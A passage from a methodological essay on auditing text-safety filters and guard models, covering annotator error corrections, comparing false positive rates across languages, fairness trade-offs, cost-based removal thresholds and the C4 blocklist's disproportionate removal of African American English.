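The two annotators were undergraduate linguistics students on an internship. They gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, and Cohen's kappa was 0.46. If both removed sentences at the same rate, these figures imply that each would have removed about 17% of the 500. They would have agreed on removing about 46 sentences and disagreed on another 75. The share of the sample that deserves removal is therefore about 9% if both must agree and about 24% if one vote is enough.

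The sample was also not random, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guard models disagreed. This is useful for studying disagreement, but at least one system is usually wrong on these sentences, so errors are probably more common in the sample than among flagged sentences in general.

Suppose 40% of the sentences that both kinds of system flag deserve removal, but only 5% of the disputed sentences, which only one kind flags. If four fifths of the sampled sentences are disputed, precision in the sample is 12%. If only half of all flagged sentences in the crawl are disputed, precision in the crawl is 22.5%. Weighting each sampled sentence by the inverse of its chance of selection would correct for this difference, but the published percentages describe only the 500 sampled sentences.

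Stranisci and colleagues fairly describe the annotation as a first-pass audit, enough to show that people often disagree with the systems but not to capture how judgements vary between cultures.

#### The Central American sentences

The most striking result in the study concerns sentences that mention Central America:

| Share of sentences flagged | Central America | Caribbean | Northern America |
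|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 99.3% | 70.9% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 98.7% | 56.2% | 61.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 95.9% | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| MD-Judge | 65.9% | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| Dolma classifier | 8.1% | 27.8% | 22.4% |
| Slur list | 0.2% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

The paper does not give the size of the Central American group, but it must have had at least about 450 sentences. The slur list flagged 0.2% of them and HateBERT flagged 0.4%, and a smaller group could not produce both percentages, so a tiny sample is not the explanation.

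Duplicated pages could explain why a blocklist of sexual words matched nearly every sentence, which is implausible for ordinary writing about Honduras or Costa Rica. A single adult website that repeated one template across hundreds of pages would produce this pattern of sexual words everywhere and almost no slurs. The paper mentions no step that removes duplicates, and its confidence intervals for these rates treat every sentence as an independent observation. If the 450 sentences come from a handful of templates, they carry about as much information as a handful of sentences. Counting the distinct websites they came from would show whether this happened.

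Even without duplicates, these flag rates are not false positive rates. If the sentences advertise pornography, a filter meant to exclude pornography was right to flag them. The same applies to the study's other group comparisons. Qwen3Guard flagged 68% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 44% of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 57% of sentences mentioning women and 42% of those mentioning men. These comparisons involve tens of thousands of sentences, but the study doesn't break down the annotators' verdicts by group, so we can't tell how many of the extra flags were mistakes.

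The denominator of the percentages is also unclear. According to the paper, the researchers calculated them on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. If so, the four filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100%, but for men they add up to 77%.

### Correcting for annotators' mistakes

An auditor who knows how often annotators make mistakes can correct for them on average. The correction that Rogan and Gladen published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) works for people as well as for model judges. It is usually written with sensitivity, here the share of harmful texts that annotators label harmful, and specificity, the share of harmless texts that they label harmless:

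true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the annotators in the worked audit, where the observed precision was 30%, correctly label 85% of harmful documents and 85% of harmless ones. The true precision is then 0.15 / 0.70, or about 21%. Of the 400 sampled documents, about 86 were harmful. The annotators recognised 73 of these and wrongly labelled 47 of the other 314 as harmful, which gives the 120 they reported. In the whole corpus, the filter removed about 314,000 harmless documents, rather than the 280,000 implied by the annotators' labels.

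When annotators mislabel harmless and harmful texts at the same rate, the observed share of harmless texts among those removed is closer to 50% than the true share. This makes a low-precision filter look better than it is and a high-precision filter look worse.

The auditor can't use the 85% specificity for the documents the filter kept. At that rate, annotators would have wrongly labelled about 300 of the 2,000 kept documents harmful, but they labelled only four harmful. Most kept documents, such as recipes and football reports, are easy to judge, whereas the removed ones include the harmless texts that most resemble abuse. The auditor therefore has to measure sensitivity and specificity on the kind of text being audited.

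These measurements add uncertainty of their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected share θ as

[p(1−p)/n + (1−θ)²·q₀(1−q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1−q₁)/m₁] / (q₀+q₁−1)²,

where p is the observed share among n texts, q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ harmful texts, and q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ harmless ones. If the auditor measures each on 100 texts, the corrected precision lies between roughly 11% and 32%. Without the correction, the interval ran from 26% to 35%. More than half of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, because most of the removed documents are harmless. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find out which kind of text needs more labels. If annotators do little better than guessing, the denominator approaches zero and, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge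 Estimation* (2026) warns, the correction becomes unstable.

The formula also shows how much annotator error could change the result of Stranisci and colleagues. Nobody measured the two students' sensitivity or specificity, so the rows below are assumptions:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True precision if the observed precision is 11.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 92% | 4% |
| 70% | 95% | 10% |
| 50% | 98% | 20% |
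| 23% | 100% | 50% |

The first row shows what 85% agreement implies if the two students were equally accurate on harmful and harmless sentences and made their mistakes independently. At least half of the filters' flags could be correct only if the students missed more than three quarters of the sentences that deserved removal. Annotator error alone is therefore unlikely to overturn the finding that most flags in this sample were wrong, but it could easily change the precision by a factor of two or more.

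### Translated and native-written test texts

Auditors often test a filter on a ready-made set of labelled texts instead of sampling a corpus. For most languages, the cheapest way to get such a set is to translate an English one. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that a translated benchmark keeps the categories of harm from its English source. Its developers instead defined 25 harm subcategories for each country from local institutions, platforms and laws. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers and concluded that translated English benchmarks represent culturally rooted harms poorly.

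Localising the texts can change the results considerably. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Abdullahi and colleagues in which guard models built mainly for English became much less accurate when the prompts were fully localised to African languages.

However, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variance in its measure of language-specific safety differences. For *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), native speakers rated 50 translated prompts per language for naturalness and fidelity, and gave none the lowest score on either scale.

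Both results concern translation quality. But even a perfect translation of American insults leaves out insults that exist only in Hausa. According to the first study, only a matched set of native-written texts would fully settle the question. Translated sets may be especially weak for measuring false positives, because they also leave out the harmless local idioms, jokes and reclaimed slurs that a filter is likely to flag by mistake.

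*SITO* (2026) audits a commercial safety filter in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian). It cites evidence that benchmarks written by language models can follow the guidelines and still be easier than human-written ones, so it uses several unrelated models to write and judge its texts.

#### What the existing datasets contain

In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) checked what multilingual safety datasets offer for individual languages. They examined 25 "slices", each the part of one resource that covers one language, with seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. They compared each paper's claims with its methods section and, where possible, with the released data.

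Hausa and Swahili each have five slices of native-written text and French has three, but almost all of the native-written harm labels in Hausa and Swahili concern hate and abuse. Neither language has native-written data on self-harm or sexual content, and the auditors found no Hausa self-harm data of any kind. An auditor with only these datasets could not measure how often a filter removes Hausa pages about suicide prevention.

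Some slices were also worse than their papers suggested. One benchmark's paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but only 300 are available. The developers of one pipeline translated policy documents into Hausa and Swahili and set a minimum quality score of 70. The Swahili documents scored 93 and the Hausa documents scored 66, but the developers released both. Four Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of tweets, so testing a filter on all four does not give four independent results.

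Only six of the 25 slices come with a figure for how well annotators agreed in that language. The values range from 0.13 for a set of Kenyan posts to 0.75 for a Hausa set, but they are not all comparable. The 0.75 comes from a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance. Under that version, the two students in the Common Crawl study would have scored 0.70 instead of 0.46 for the same answers.

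Only one auditor rated each slice, and three languages can't represent all low-resource languages. The gaps also don't simply follow the amount of data available. A project about an election produced native-written data on misinformation in Swahili, but there is none in French.

### Native speakers and model judges

When native speakers are hard to find, auditors are tempted to use a language model to label the texts instead. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used models as judges in multilingual work. In 23, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, sometimes only in English. Eight papers reported no check of the judge's reliability, and three of those eight used the judge on text in low-resource languages.

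How well model judges agree with people depends on the task and the language. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers of five Indian languages checked 320 of a model's labels each and agreed with it almost perfectly, except in Telugu, where they rejected 68 labels. The model only had to decide whether a chatbot had refused a request, which is easier than deciding whether a text is harmful. On the harder task, *IndicSafe* (2026) measured a kappa of 0.69 in Hindi and 0.57 in Nepali between GPT-4o and human annotators. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports agreement above 85% in most languages, with notably worse results in Igbo.

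Judges also tend to err in one direction. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a model matched 86.4% of the human labels on a set of about 7,800 texts. It labelled 748 texts as hateful that people had not, and missed only 270 that people had. In an audit, such a judge would confirm many of a filter's mistaken flags and make the filter look more precise than it is.

Knowledge of local events also matters. Annotators for *ParsHate* (2026), a set of Persian tweets, disagreed in 38% of cases where hate took the form of a cultural or historical reference. One sarcastic tweet said that the Iran nuclear deal was so good that people were still looking for its results. The annotators judged it ordinary political criticism, but GPT-5 labelled it hateful.

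Translating texts into English first can make model judges more accurate, as it did in six of seven low-resource languages in *Translate, then Detect* (2025). But *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that a judge labelled more Igbo and Swahili responses harmful after translation than it had in the original language. An auditor who translates first therefore still needs native speakers to check a sample of the labels. Native speakers are also a demanding standard for the filters themselves. When Sabadin and colleagues compared five open moderation systems with individual native speakers in eleven languages, the systems fell short in 51 of 55 cases.

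### When no single label is correct

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that every text has a true label, which annotators sometimes get wrong. Lee and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, treating human disagreement as absent or already resolved. The assumption is reasonable for some texts. The annotator's first answer was probably a mistake if they change it when they see the same text a week later, or when someone explains a dialect word.

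Other disagreements would remain even if annotators knew more. The students in the Common Crawl study proposed removing some sentences about sex work because the sentences treated women as commodities, and keeping others because removing them would make sex workers less visible. Both positions are reasoned, and a third annotator's vote would not settle which is right.

Annotators sometimes disagree because of the categories they are given. For the Kenyan set with a kappa of 0.13, local fact-checkers sorted posts into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech, a scale designed for comparing countries. Onuoha and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the scale rather than the annotators, since agreement was highest where members of the language community had designed the categories. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving the same annotators a different scale.

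A written policy settles some cases. If an operator bans attacks on people based on their race, an annotator who labels an anti-Black post harmless has misapplied the policy, even if they sincerely see nothing wrong with the post. But the policy can't settle cases it doesn't mention, and somebody still has to choose the policy.

An auditor can at least report the disagreement between annotators instead of averaging their judgments. Suppose annotators from two communities each label the same 400 removed documents. The first group finds 80 of them harmful, and the second group finds those 80 harmful and 100 others as well. The filter's precision is then 20% or 45%, depending on whose standards the operator adopts, and the average of 32.5% matches neither group's view. The auditor would give readers more information by reporting that both groups consider 80 removals correct and 220 wrong, and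 that they disagree about the remaining 100.

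## How should error rates be compared between languages?

An auditor who wants to know whether a filter serves some languages worse than others can estimate its error rate in each and take the gap between the highest and the lowest. Sabadin and colleagues want evaluators to make this gap a headline result, but they also show that it can be large even when the filter treats every language the same.

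### Why the gap misleads

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless texts in each of ten languages, and the auditor tests it on 100 harmless texts per language. Each estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the ten results will differ by chance. The highest will typically be about one and a half standard errors above 10%, and the lowest about as far below it. In simulations, Sabadin and colleagues found that the gap between the highest and lowest averaged 9.2 points with 100 texts per language and 4.6 points with 400.

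The table gives the average gap in percentage points when the true error rate is 10% everywhere:

| Languages compared | 50 texts each | 100 texts each | 400 texts each | 800 texts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Chance alone produces a gap between the highest and lowest false positive rates measured across languages. Quadrupling the number of texts per language only halves this gap, and adding languages widens it. The same filter will therefore look less fair in an audit of twenty languages than in an audit of five.

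Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that other common summaries have the same bias, including the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest and the average distance from the mean. They imagine a spam classifier tested on texts in 40 languages by writers in 15 age groups. If the texts are spread evenly, the classifier will seem more unequal by language than by age even when the true variation is identical, because each language has fewer texts than each age group.

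The bootstrap is the usual way to put a confidence interval around such a statistic. For each language, the auditor draws 100 texts with replacement from the 100 tested, recalculates the gap, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. But the gap is a maximum minus a minimum, so it can't be negative and the interval can't extend below zero. The observed rates also already differ by chance, and resampling adds further chance differences. In the simulations of Sabadin and colleagues, with ten varieties, the bootstrap interval never contained a true gap of zero. It contained a true gap of 10 points in only 64% to 76% of runs, rather than the intended 95%.

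### The permutation test

A better approach is to ask how large the gap would be if language made no difference. Suppose the filter flags 5, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 16 of the 100 harmless texts in the ten languages, a gap of 11 points. A permutation test then works as follows:

1. The auditor pools all 1,000 results, of which 100 are flags.
2. A computer shuffles them, deals 100 back to each language and calculates the gap.
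3. It repeats this several thousand times. The average shuffled gap is the gap expected under equal service, and the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

Here the average shuffled gap is about 9 points, and roughly a quarter of shuffles produce a gap of 11 points or more. The audit therefore gives little reason to think the filter treats the languages differently. The gap would have to reach about 14 points before fewer than 5% of shuffles matched it.

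*Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) recommends shuffling the language labels separately within harmful and harmless texts, so that a difference in prevalence isn't mistaken for a difference in error rates. It also warns about more complicated measures, such as how often a classifier scores a harmful text above a harmless one. The sampling variance of such a measure can differ between two languages even when its true value is the same, and a permutation test on the raw difference can then produce far too many false alarms. Dividing the difference by its estimated standard error, in the real data and in every shuffle, corrects this in large samples.

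Related texts, such as test sentences from one template or documents from one website, have to stay together in the shuffle, because the filter will probably treat them alike. Sabadin and colleagues had only about 20 templates per language for one type of hate speech, which made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as with independent texts.

A small p-value shows that the filter's false positive rate differs between languages, but not which languages have the higher rates. The language with the highest observed rate is the obvious candidate, but that rate is probably an overestimate, since it is the highest partly by chance. In the example where every true rate is 10%, the highest of the ten observed rates would average 14% or 15%. Testing that language again on new texts removes this bias.

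Testing 50 languages separately against English at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms on average if no language truly differed. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, compare 50 languages with English and widen the intervals so that all 50 contain the true differences at once with 95% probability. A language counts as different from English only if its widened interval excludes zero.

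### How many texts a comparison needs

Sabadin and colleagues also calculated how many texts an auditor needs to find a single variety with a higher error rate than the rest. If the other varieties have an error rate of 10%, about 200 texts per variety give an 80% chance of detecting one with a rate of 20%. Detecting a rate of 15% with the same chance takes about 800 texts per variety. These sample sizes hardly change whether the auditor compares 5 varieties or 20.

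An auditor needs a separate set of texts for each language and each kind of error. At 200 texts per set, ten languages and two kinds of error require 4,000 labelled texts, and separate results for threats, slurs and sexual content would require 12,000. The texts used to measure recall also have to be harmful. In a language where 0.2% of texts are harmful, an auditor would have to sample about 100,000 texts at random to get 200 harmful ones.

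The 10% baseline suits test sets of deliberately difficult texts. Over a whole corpus, false positive rates are lower and smaller differences matter. By the standard formula for two proportions, detecting the difference between a 2% rate in one language and a 4% rate in another with 80% power requires about 1,140 random harmless texts in each language. Sampling the removed documents separately, as in the worked audit, takes far fewer labels.

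### Measuring variation across all the languages

The gap uses only the two most extreme languages. The variance uses all of them, and its bias has a simple form: on average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the second part. With K languages, observed rates Yₖ and nₖ texts in each, the corrected variance is

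Σ(Yₖ − Ȳ)² / (K−1) − (1/K) Σ Yₖ(1−Yₖ)/nₖ,

and a negative result counts as zero. In the example with 5 to 16 flags per language, the observed variance is 11.1 squared percentage points and the average sampling variance is 8.9. The difference of 2.2 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.5 points between languages, compared with 3.3 points before the correction.

A bootstrap interval for this variance needs a second correction. Resampling roughly doubles the chance variation, so within each resample the auditor subtracts

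2Y(1−Y)/n − Y(1−Y)/n²

for each language, again averaged over the languages. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with 10 to 90 texts each, or 50 each. Nominal 95% intervals with both corrections contained the true variance in 93% to 99.7% of runs. With one correction the figure was at most 68%, and it was zero when all groups had the same true rate.

The corrections can change whether groups appear to differ. The team trained a model to predict incomes from US census records. Its recall appeared to differ by race and by age when the intervals were uncorrected, but the corrected intervals for those differences included zero.

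A variance can still hide one badly served language. If a filter's false positive rate is 10% in 49 languages and 40% in the fiftieth, the standard deviation is only about 4 points. This is a good reason to also report the rate and interval for the worst-served variety, as Sabadin and colleagues do.

### Three equalities that conflict

So far the auditor has compared one error rate at a time. A developer may want a filter to have the same precision, the same recall and the same false positive rate in every language. Unless the filter is perfect, this is impossible when prevalence differs. The reason is that precision equals πr / (πr + (1−π)f), where π is prevalence, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. Solving for f gives

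f = π/(1−π) × (1−precision)/precision × r.

If precision and recall are both 80%, the last two factors multiply to 0.2. The false positive rate is then about 2.2% in a language where 10% of texts are harmful, and 0.2% where 1% are. A developer who fixes any two of the measures can calculate the third:

| Same in both languages | Result at 10% prevalence | Result at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision 80%, recall 80% | false positive rate 2.2% | false positive rate 0.2% |
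| Recall 80%, false positive rate 2.2% | precision 80% | precision 27% |
| Precision 80%, false positive rate 0.2% | recall 7% | recall 80% |

Prevalence can differ almost this much between countries that share a language. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled 20,000 tweets from each of four countries where Twitter users mainly write in English, and judged 1.7% of the Indian tweets and 0.2% of the Kenyan ones hateful. A filter with 80% precision and recall in both countries would wrongly flag about one harmless tweet in 290 in India and one in 2,500 in Kenya.

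The formula comes from a dispute about COMPAS, a score used in criminal courts to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be true. In the data from one Florida county, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal precision for both groups had to differ between them in its false positive rate, its false negative rate, or both.

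Neither moving the threshold nor using scores without one avoids the conflict. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, harmful cases have the same average score in both groups, and so do harmless cases. It proves that all three can hold only if prevalence is equal in both groups or prediction is perfect. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction.

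### Which equality matters?

When a filter deletes posts automatically, its false positive rate is the chance that a harmless post will be deleted. If the rate is 2% in one dialect and 10% in another, speakers of the second dialect lose five times the share of their harmless posts. This is the best argument for equal false positive rates, at least for filters that delete automatically.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal false positive rates do not show unfairness. A group with a higher prevalence of the trait being predicted tends to have a higher false positive rate, even if the same evidence leads to the same decision for everyone. The paper instead considers miscalibrated scores and unjustified differences between thresholds unfair.

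The objection is persuasive for whole corpora, because the false positive rate depends heavily on how much easily classified text they contain. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 20,000 of a language's million harmless documents. If the crawler then adds a million weather reports and the filter flags none of them, the false positive rate falls from 2% to 1%, but the filter still removes the same 20,000 documents. The objection is weaker when an auditor tests similar harmless texts in each language, such as quotations that condemn a slur. A large difference on such matched texts suggests that the filter does misclassify one language more often.

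Calibration isn't a sufficient test of fairness. If a filter gave every text in a dialect the same score, equal to the share of that dialect's texts that are abusive, it would be calibrated but couldn't distinguish abusive texts from harmless ones. And if annotators mistake harmless dialect for abuse, as in the tweet collections that Sap and colleagues examined, a filter can be calibrated to the annotators' labels and still wrongly remove many texts in that dialect. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes both problems in decisions about loans and bail.

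Equal precision matters most to reviewers, because a flagged text is then equally likely to be harmful in every language. But a filter can achieve high precision by flagging only the most blatant abuse, and the bottom row of the table shows how little it might catch. Equal recall matters to the people targeted by harmful messages, because each message then has the same chance of removal. It still doesn't protect speakers equally if harmful texts are more common in some languages than in others. Out of every 1,000 texts, a filter with 80% recall misses about 20 harmful ones if 10% of texts are harmful, and about 2 if 1% are.

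The right measure to compare across languages depends on what happens after a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal miss rates for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for decisions such as detention. Calibration matters more when a person reads the score and sets one threshold. By this reasoning, the fast classifier in a two-stage moderation system should have similar miss rates across languages, and a filter that deletes posts without review should have similar false positive rates.

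Making two error rates equal doesn't necessarily help anyone. In a worked example in the same book, lowering one group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the other group's. The only change is that more people in the first group receive wrongful decisions.

### A threshold based on costs

Instead of making error rates equal, a developer can ask which decision does less harm for each text. Suppose a text has probability q of being harmful. Removing it has an expected cost of (1−q) × cost(false positive), and keeping it has an expected cost of q × cost(miss). Removing it is better when

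q × cost(miss) > (1−q) × cost(false positive),

which rearranges to

q > cost(false positive) / (cost(false positive) + cost(miss)).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a rule for setting the removal threshold from how bad a miss is relative to a false positive, when correct decisions carry no penalty. If a miss is four times as bad as a false positive, the developer should remove every text whose probability of harm exceeds 20%. If a false positive is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 80%.

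The rule doesn't include prevalence, because an accurate probability already reflects it. If each kind of error does the same harm in every language, the threshold is also the same. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer this approach to equal error rates, and accept that error rates will then usually differ between groups.

After the attacks on Israel in October 2023, Meta lowered its threshold for offensive content in the region from 80% to 40%, and later to 25% for Palestinians, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the 80% threshold would imply that a false positive is four times as bad as a miss, and the 25% threshold that a miss is three times as bad as a false positive. With the later thresholds, Meta would remove a Palestinian post that scored 30% but keep an Israeli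 post with the same score.

Meta said it lowered the threshold because more comments from Palestinians broke its rules. Higher prevalence alone doesn't justify a lower threshold, for the reason above. It could if the classifier had been trained on data from calmer times and its scores did not yet reflect the surge. Meta could also have argued that missing a violent post had become more harmful, and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes the lower thresholds as a way to prioritise safety. PBS reported that the board also found that the lower thresholds made mistaken removals more likely, and that Meta had not returned to the earlier thresholds by 11 December.

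### The same standard can need different scores

The cost rule applies to the true probability of harm, which may be very different from a classifier's score. Classifiers often learn from equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, as the Apertus ones did. If prevalence is the only difference between such a training set and the language, Elkan's correction amounts to converting the score to odds and multiplying by π/(1−π). A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Where 5% of texts are harmful, the corrected probability is about 32%, and where 0.2% are harmful, it is about 1.8%. To apply the same standard in both languages and remove only texts that are more likely harmful than not, the developer would need a score threshold of 0.95 in the first and 0.998 in the second.

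Scores can also become less reliable in languages the model handles less well. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that return a probability for each possible answer to a question. At a confidence threshold where accepted answers were 95% accurate in English, they were 90% accurate in Tamil, so the error rate doubled. Overconfidence increased most on safety tasks in Swahili, where it was 11.6 points higher than in English.

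Setting a separate threshold for each language corrects much of this but requires labelled data. Average accuracy on new items was 93.7% with 50 labelled items per language and 94.7% with 200. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested similar models in 51 language settings and also concluded that each language needs its own calibration sample, even if the average calibration error is low in every language.

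When harm is rare, a random calibration sample is nearly useless, since 500 texts at 0.2% prevalence contain about one harmful text. But the developer only needs to know how often texts near the threshold are harmful. Suppose the threshold is meant to be the score at which a text has a 50% chance of being harmful. If native speakers label 100 texts that score just above it and find only 20 harmful, the threshold is clearly too low.

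Changing the threshold doesn't make a classifier better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. To restore 95% accuracy in Tamil, Du and colleagues could accept only 60% of the answers, compared with 85% in English. Yao and colleagues found a similar gap in requests to a voice assistant. Even with each language's threshold set for a 5% error rate, the share of requests that three commercial models could handle was 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other languages. Neither study measured harm detection alone, but the same limit would apply to a filter. Requiring equally strong evidence in every language will usually catch less harm in the languages where the classifier is weaker.

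### Should scarce text get a higher threshold?

A developer could also set different thresholds because the harm from each error differs between languages. In pretraining data, a harmless page is more valuable when there are few others like it. Suppose a false positive in English does a quarter as much harm as a miss, which gives a threshold of 20%. If a harmless page in a language with less data is twelve times as valuable, a false positive there does three times as much harm as a miss, and the threshold rises to 75%.

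This calculation assumes that a miss does the same harm in both languages, but it may do more in the smaller one, because one hateful page is also a larger share of a small corpus. If scarcity made a miss twelve times as harmful too, the ratio would be unchanged and the threshold would stay at 20%. Scarcity justifies a higher threshold only if it raises the value of harmless text by more than it raises the damage from harmful text. That is plausible for local knowledge that a model can't learn from other languages, but much less so for material such as images or descriptions of child abuse, where the harm from keeping a document has little to do with how much other text exists.

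A higher threshold leaves more harmful text in the data, and speakers of the smaller language may then get a model that is more likely to abuse them. The developer can at least calculate this trade-off. Suppose 1,000 documents have probabilities of being harmful between 20% and 75%, with an average of 40%. Raising the threshold from 20% to 75% keeps about 600 harmless documents and 400 harmful ones. Count each harmful document kept as a loss of 1 unit. Under the weights assumed for the smaller language, each harmless document removed is a loss of 3 units, so raising the threshold prevents a loss of 1,800 units and adds a loss of 400. Under the English weights, each harmless document removed is a loss of only 0.25 units, so the same change prevents a loss of 150 units and adds a loss of 400.

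Later safeguards can also reduce the damage. A developer can train the finished model to refuse abusive requests and put a guard model in front of it, but the model can't learn from a harmless page that the filter removed. This answers the objection only if the safeguards work in the language concerned, and they are often weakest in the languages with the least text. The Apertus developers left most languages without any toxicity filter, which has the same effect as setting the highest possible threshold. This policy is easier to defend if the developer also tests what the model writes in those languages.

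On a social platform, the scarcity of text in a language is no reason for a higher threshold. A Hausa speaker whose harmless post is removed doesn't lose more because fewer people write in Hausa, and the target of a threat doesn't suffer less. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that when the costs and benefits of a decision fall mainly within one community, the threshold that is best overall is also best for that community, provided that the costs are similar for everyone. Speakers of a language receive most of the abuse written in it and write most of the posts that a filter wrongly removes, so they have the best claim to decide how to weigh these harms. But the person whose post is wrongly removed is usually not the person who is threatened. When the classifier is unsure, an operator can avoid choosing between them by deleting only the highest-scoring posts and sending the next group to reviewers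 who speak the language.

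## What do pretraining filters remove from dialects of English?

To compare a filter's error rates between dialects, an auditor has to know which dialect each text is in and whether the text is harmful. Audits of English pretraining data have used software to guess the dialect, and none has had people label harm separately for each dialect. Auditors can therefore estimate how much of each dialect a filter removes, but not how much of the removed text was harmless.

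### The blocklist audit of C4

The C4 corpus comes from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and excludes every document that contained any word on a blocklist. The list's original purpose was to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It includes "sex", "porn" and a reclaimed form of a racial slur that many Black speakers use among themselves.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, removing about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because longer documents have more chances to contain a listed word. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained.

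The team then ran a dialect model over both versions. The model estimates how closely each document's vocabulary resembles tweets from neighbourhoods with different ethnic compositions, and the team assigned each document to the highest-scoring category.

| Dialect category | Share of documents removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
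| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

After filtering, 97.8% of the documents were in the White-aligned category, 0.09% in the Hispanic-aligned one and 0.07% in the African American one.

A later audit, *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), provides a check on the first row. It applied the same dialect model to twelve English pretraining corpora, including C4 with and without the blocklist. It counted 447,032 documents in African American English (which it calls African American Language) without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, so the blocklist removed 37%. It is unclear why this is lower than 42%, but either figure is about five times the rate for all documents. Documents in African American English were still less than 1% of everything the blocklist removed.

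### Removal rates are not error rates

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law, politics, religion and the care of infants. Not all of the other 69% were false positives, because some clusters consisted of hate speech. A cluster's main topic also doesn't show whether each document in it is harmful.

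The audit's only manual check for harm covered documents mentioning sexual orientation, the identity most strongly associated with removal among those tested. In that check, 22% of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were not offensive or sexual. These percentages are consistent with samples of 50 documents each, which would give 95% intervals of 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay". Several of the harmless documents discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

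No such check exists for dialects, and very different error rates could produce the same removal rates. Suppose the blocklist catches 90% of harmful documents and wrongly removes 5% of harmless ones in every dialect. It would then remove 6.2% of White-aligned documents if 1.4% of them were harmful, and 42% of African American English documents if 44% of them were harmful. If instead only 1.4% were harmful in both categories and the blocklist still caught 90% of those, the same removal rates would imply a false positive rate of 5% for White-aligned documents and 41% for African American English documents.

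A prevalence of 44% seems implausibly high for ordinary writing, and the reclaimed slur on the list is a specific reason to expect more false positives in African American English. But the dialect model selects pages by vocabulary, and some of that vocabulary may also be common in explicit lyrics or spam, so the documents in this category may not be ordinary writing.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build web corpora. Their evidence on medical and legal pages supports this without any assumption about dialect, and so does their point that people can express hatred without using a listed word.

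### How the dialect model works

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) introduced the model in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They collected 59 million tweets sent in the United States in 2013 with location data, and looked up the census figures for each sender's neighbourhood, typically an area of 600 to 3,000 people. The model learned four sets of word frequencies from this data, one each for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian populations. It treats a text as a mixture of the four, without using word order or grammar. A text's score for a category is roughly the share of its words that the model attributes to that category.

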